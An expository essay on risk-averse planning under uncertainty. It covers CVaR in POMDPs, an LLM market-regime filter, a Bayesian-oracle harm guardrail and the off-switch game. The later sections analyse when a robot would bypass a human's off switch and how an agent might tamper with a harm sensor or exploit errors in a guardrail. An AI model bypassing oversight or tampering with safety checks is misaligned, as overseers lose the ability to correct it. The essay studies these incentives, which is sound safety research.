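An agent that minimizes its average loss can often ignore an unlikely hypothesis and still choose the right action. A cautious agent can do this less often, because the outcomes it most wants to avoid may occur only under unlikely hypotheses.

Suppose the world is in one of three states, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Action A loses 0, 5 and 100 points in those states, and action B always loses 6. An agent could compare the actions by their expected loss or by their worst case, the largest loss in any state that is still possible. It could also use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome, for example by allowing at most a 1% chance of losing more than 10 points. Or it could use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst 5%, or some other chosen share, of outcomes.

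| Measure | A | B | A without the third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2.4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Worst case | 100 | 6 | 5 |
| Chance of losing more than 10 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 43 | 6 | 5 |

The worst 5% of A's outcomes consists of the 2% state and part of the 8% state, so A's CVaR is

(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 5) / 0.05 = 43

An agent that uses CVaR therefore picks B. If it drops the third state, as a top-k list holding 98% of the probability would, A's CVaR falls to 5 and the agent picks A. An agent that uses expected loss picks A with or without the third state, so dropping it does no harm. With all three states, the CVaR agent prefers B whenever it averages over less than the worst 40% of outcomes. Making the agent more cautious can't correct for the missing state, because A then never appears to lose more than 5 and even an agent that considers only the worst case picks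 A.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use a general formula for the CVaR of a loss L over the worst share α:

CVaR_α(L) = min over w of { w + E[(L − w)⁺] / α }

Here (L − w)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds w, or zero if it doesn't. For action A the best w is 5, which gives 5 + 0.02 × 95 / 0.05 = 43. They also prove that an error in the belief can change CVaR by at most ε/α times the range of losses. Here ε is the largest error that the belief causes in the probability that the loss is at or below any given value. Dropping the third state makes ε equal to 0.02, so CVaR can change by at most 40 points, and it actually changes by 38. The same error changes the expected loss by only 2.

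A cautious agent also needs more particles. A filter that draws 20 independent particles has a 67% chance of missing the state with 2% probability. With 200 particles, the chance is 1.8%.

The worst-case rule needs only a list of possible states, but it can rule out an action because of a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 7 points. An agent with probabilities can adjust its caution to how likely the loss is. In the example, the CVaR agent would switch to A if the probability of the third state fell below about 0.05%. Checking whether an agent is calibrated at probabilities that small would take thousands of cases.

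### Why the belief may not be enough

For an agent that minimizes expected loss, the belief is a sufficient statistic. Past losses add the same amount to the total under every plan, so they can't change which plan is best. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) attributes this to the linearity of expectation and notes that the belief no longer appears sufficient when the agent optimizes a risk measure instead.

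Suppose an agent wants to minimize its expected loss beyond 10 points, which is the term E[(L − w)⁺] in the CVaR formula with w = 10. It can accept a sure loss of 3, or gamble, with a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 11.

| Lost so far | Expected excess if it accepts the loss of 3 | Expected excess if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent should accept the certain loss in the first case and gamble in the second, although its belief about the world is the same in both. A system such as the Belief-State Engine, which passes only the current belief to the component that chooses the action, would also have to pass a running total of losses.

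The agent may not know its total loss so far. For example, a pipe may have a hidden leak that loses the agent 1 point an hour. If the agent believes there is a 30% chance of a leak, it also needs to know how long the leak may have lasted. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) proves that an agent with a general utility function over its total loss can plan optimally if it tracks the joint distribution of the hidden state and the loss so far. If it discounts later losses, it also needs the current discount weight. When the losses depend only on things the agent can observe, the joint distribution reduces to the ordinary belief and one running total.

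The problem also becomes simpler if the agent's disutility grows exponentially with its total loss L, as e^(γL). The agent then needs only one number per state, as in an ordinary belief. That number is the state's probability multiplied by the average of e^(γL) over the losses the agent could have had so far if that state were true. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the agent has lost nothing if the first is true and 10 points if the second is true. With γ = 0.1, the adjusted weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The agent still believes the states are equally likely, so an auditor who read these weights as its belief would wrongly think the agent was badly calibrated.

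### Three places to apply CVaR

A planner can apply CVaR to the total loss, to the value of the next belief, or to the loss at each step. The first example shows the difference if the agent can also check its state, without losing points, before choosing between A and B. It would then pick A in the first two states and B in the third, for losses of 0, 5 and 6 respectively.

| What CVaR applies to (worst 5%) | A now | B now | Check first |
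|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 43 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Value of the next belief | 2.4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Loss at each step | 43 | 6 | 0.5 |

The second planner chooses A without checking, so it turns down free information and accepts a 2% chance of losing 100 points. It is pessimistic about what it might learn but averages the immediate loss over its current belief. An agent can therefore keep every hypothesis and use a risk measure, yet still overlook the risk of a large loss under its current belief.

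Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, built planners of this second kind. Their method repeats the CVaR calculation at each future step:

V(b) = min over a of { c(b, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(b′)] }

where c(b, a) is the expected immediate loss and b′ is the next belief. They adapted two existing planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, which both use particles and search trees. With α = 0.1, the new versions reduced the iterated risk measure by 17% and 37% on LaserTag, a pursuit task in a grid, and by 35% and 51% on LightDark, a navigation task in which the accuracy of position readings depends on location. This is the measure that the new planners minimize and the old ones don't, so some improvement was to be expected. The researchers also estimated it from five sampled futures at each step, so the "worst 10%" was simply the worst of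 the five.

The guarantees for this method weaken quickly as it becomes more cautious, because errors grow by a factor of 1/α at every step. Over ten steps, one term in the error bound rises from 55 at α = 1 to about 1.2 billion at α = 0.1.

The later planner from Pariente and Indelman applies CVaR to the loss at each step, so its bound contains only one factor of 1/α. Developers can adapt any standard planner to this method by changing how it calculates the immediate loss. Pariente and Indelman tested the method on four tasks, with α = 0.1 and 500 episodes per setting: versions of LightDark and LaserTag, a task where the agent had to push an object past an obstacle, and one where it had to avoid two ghosts in a small version of Pac-Man. The table shows the results for planners based on POMCPOW.

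| Average per episode | Ordinary | Iterated CVaR | CVaR at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, obstacle hits | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| LaserTag, steps in danger areas | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man, ghost collisions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Pushing, obstacle collisions | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pushing, goal reached | 64% | 71% | 33% |

Both risk-averse versions avoided danger better than the ordinary planner. But with PFT-DPW, the iterated version did less well and had more collisions than the ordinary planner on the pushing task. The per-step version reduced danger on every task with both planners.

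In the pushing task, however, the per-step planner reached the goal about half as often as the ordinary one. The object had to pass close to the obstacle, and the planner often took a detour or gave up. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the chosen value of α, which a user could raise to accept more collisions and reach more goals.

These results don't isolate the value of keeping several hypotheses about the state. In LaserTag, for example, each step in a danger area earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so an ordinary planner gains nothing on average by staying out, even when its exact position is known. The penalties in the other three tasks are also random. A planner that kept only the most likely position but applied CVaR to these penalties might also have avoided much of the danger.

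### A belief over market regimes

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, applies a similar idea to a language model that assesses financial markets. The system assumes that the market is always in one of four hidden regimes, called risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. It updates its belief as follows:

1. It predicts today's probabilities b̃ from yesterday's belief, using fixed probabilities of moving between regimes.
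2. A language model reads market evidence and returns its own probability q for each regime.
3. The system combines the two and rescales the result: b(s) ∝ q(s)^η · b̃(s).

The setting η determines how much weight the language model's output gets, from none at 0 to full weight at 1. Suppose the prediction is 80% neutral and 20% crisis, and the language model's output is 20% neutral and 80% crisis. The new belief in a crisis is 50% with η = 1 and 33% with η = 0.5.

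Dixon ran the system on daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large US companies and SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index. A simple rule turned each belief into a position in SPY. The position ranged from fully invested, when the belief put all its probability on the risk-on regime, to an equally large bet against the market, when it put all its probability on crisis. Neutral was the most likely regime 84% of the time. The probabilities of risk-off and crisis rose during the tariff dispute of March and April 2025, and the probability of crisis rose again during the conflict between Israel and Iran in June. The portfolio returned 4.4% a year, and its average loss on the worst 5% of days was 1.59%.

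Dixon presents the portfolio as a way to measure the consequences of acting on the belief, not as a test of investment skill. But he reports no comparison with another method, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the filter or the four regimes improved any decision. He also leaves η and the probabilities of moving between regimes out of his list of settings, and he reports no Brier score, although he recommends it as a check on calibration.

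Dixon says the filter is Bayesian only once someone has fixed the regimes, the transition probabilities and η. A fully Bayesian version would put priors on the transition probabilities and η, then learn both from data. A more basic problem is that Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence in each regime, but the language model provides the probability of each regime given the evidence. If the model's probabilities already include an assumption that neutral markets are common, the filter counts that assumption again every day.

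For example, suppose there are only two regimes, neutral and crisis, the regime never changes, and η = 1. On days when the data are uninformative, the language model outputs 75% neutral and 25% crisis. Over three such days, the filter's belief in neutral rises from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96, without any evidence. A lower η slows this but doesn't stop it. A developer could correct the error by dividing q by the probabilities the model gives when it has no data.

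Dixon combines the belief with recent losses in a daily risk score:

Belief-at-Risk = H · (1 + D) · CVaR

H is the entropy of the belief, scaled from 0 to 1, and D measures how far the belief has moved since the previous day. The CVaR comes from the last 60 trading days, so it doesn't show what the agent could lose in a regime it considers possible but hasn't recently experienced.

Hypothesis collapse can also improve the score. If the agent becomes certain of one regime, H and therefore the score fall to zero, even if the agent is wrong and about to lose heavily. Dixon warns that a confident agent with a wrong model can be dangerous. An operator would therefore need a separate alarm for beliefs that become certain without enough evidence.

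### Bounding harm with every plausible theory

The states in these examples are facts about the present situation, but an agent may also be unsure how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is a plausibility threshold, not a share of outcomes as in CVaR.) If S is the set of theories it keeps, the central result is

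P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over i in S of P(harm | theory i)

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, misleading evidence never pushes the posterior probability of the true theory below δ times its prior.

Suppose three theories start out equally likely and now have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. They put the probability that an action will cause harm at 0%, 1% and 80%. The average prediction is 1.7%, so a guardrail that used the average and allowed risks of up to 5% would permit the action. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167. The third theory then stays in the set, so the cautious guardrail uses its 80% prediction and blocks the action. If the agent had deleted the third theory, the highest prediction would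 be 1% and the guardrail would permit the action.

In this example, the first two theories together have a probability of 98%, so the guardrail probably blocked a nearly harmless action. Bengio and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment with a simulated slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much. The agent chose among ten arms for up to 25 steps. At the start, it considered 1,024 vectors equally likely to determine the payouts. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average prediction.

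In that game, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, so the theorem applies only when the agent is very cautious. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list. Adding theories makes that more likely, but if all start with equal probability, each addition lowers the true theory's prior, and α has to fall with it. A developer who doesn't know that prior can't tell whether a given α is low enough.

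Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, an idea they credit to Cohen and Hutter (2020). They also point out that calculating the probability of every theory is intractable in realistic settings, and that an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximate guardrail.

Small risks also add up over a task. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

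An agent has to keep some theories even though no observation so far can tell them apart. For example, a sensor might report actual harm, or it might report only what someone records as harm. These two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works. An agent that keeps only the second has no reason to avoid tampering with the sensor. If it also keeps the first, and tampering is harmful under that theory, the guardrail can block the attempt.

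### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent can also be unsure about which outcomes people consider good. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but the robot doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The robot's aim is to maximize value for the human, so it compares

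E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This advantage is the value of information again, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

Suppose the robot gives an 80% probability to U = 10 and a 20% probability to U = −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the robot drops the second hypothesis, both options appear to be worth 10, so it no longer has a reason to defer. This robot defers because doing so has a higher expected value, not because it is averse to risk like the CVaR agent.

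The difference matters more if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 8 − 12e to the uncertain robot, so it defers as long as e is below one third. To the robot that is certain of U = 10, deferring is worth 10 − 10e, so any chance of error is a reason to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of U should defer only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates a preference. When the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

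However, uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only if at least one of its hypotheses favors not acting. A robot that gives an 80% probability to U = 10 and 20% to U = 5 has no such reason, even if the true value is −20, because its prior gives that value no probability. The robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, so an overconfident model of human preferences removes the incentive to defer when people most need to correct the robot.

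Deferring can also be the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because the passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. In the numerical example, asking is worth 4 points more than acting, so if waiting for an answer loses 5 points, the robot should act at once. A robot whose prior gives too much weight to harmful outcomes may also constantly interrupt people to ask whether it can take harmless actions.

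Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze human error by assuming that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution and that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that such assumptions are typically unrealistic and works out what the robot would choose given any belief and any pattern of human error. In this general model, the robot may still bypass the human, depending on what it believes about the action and the human's judgment.
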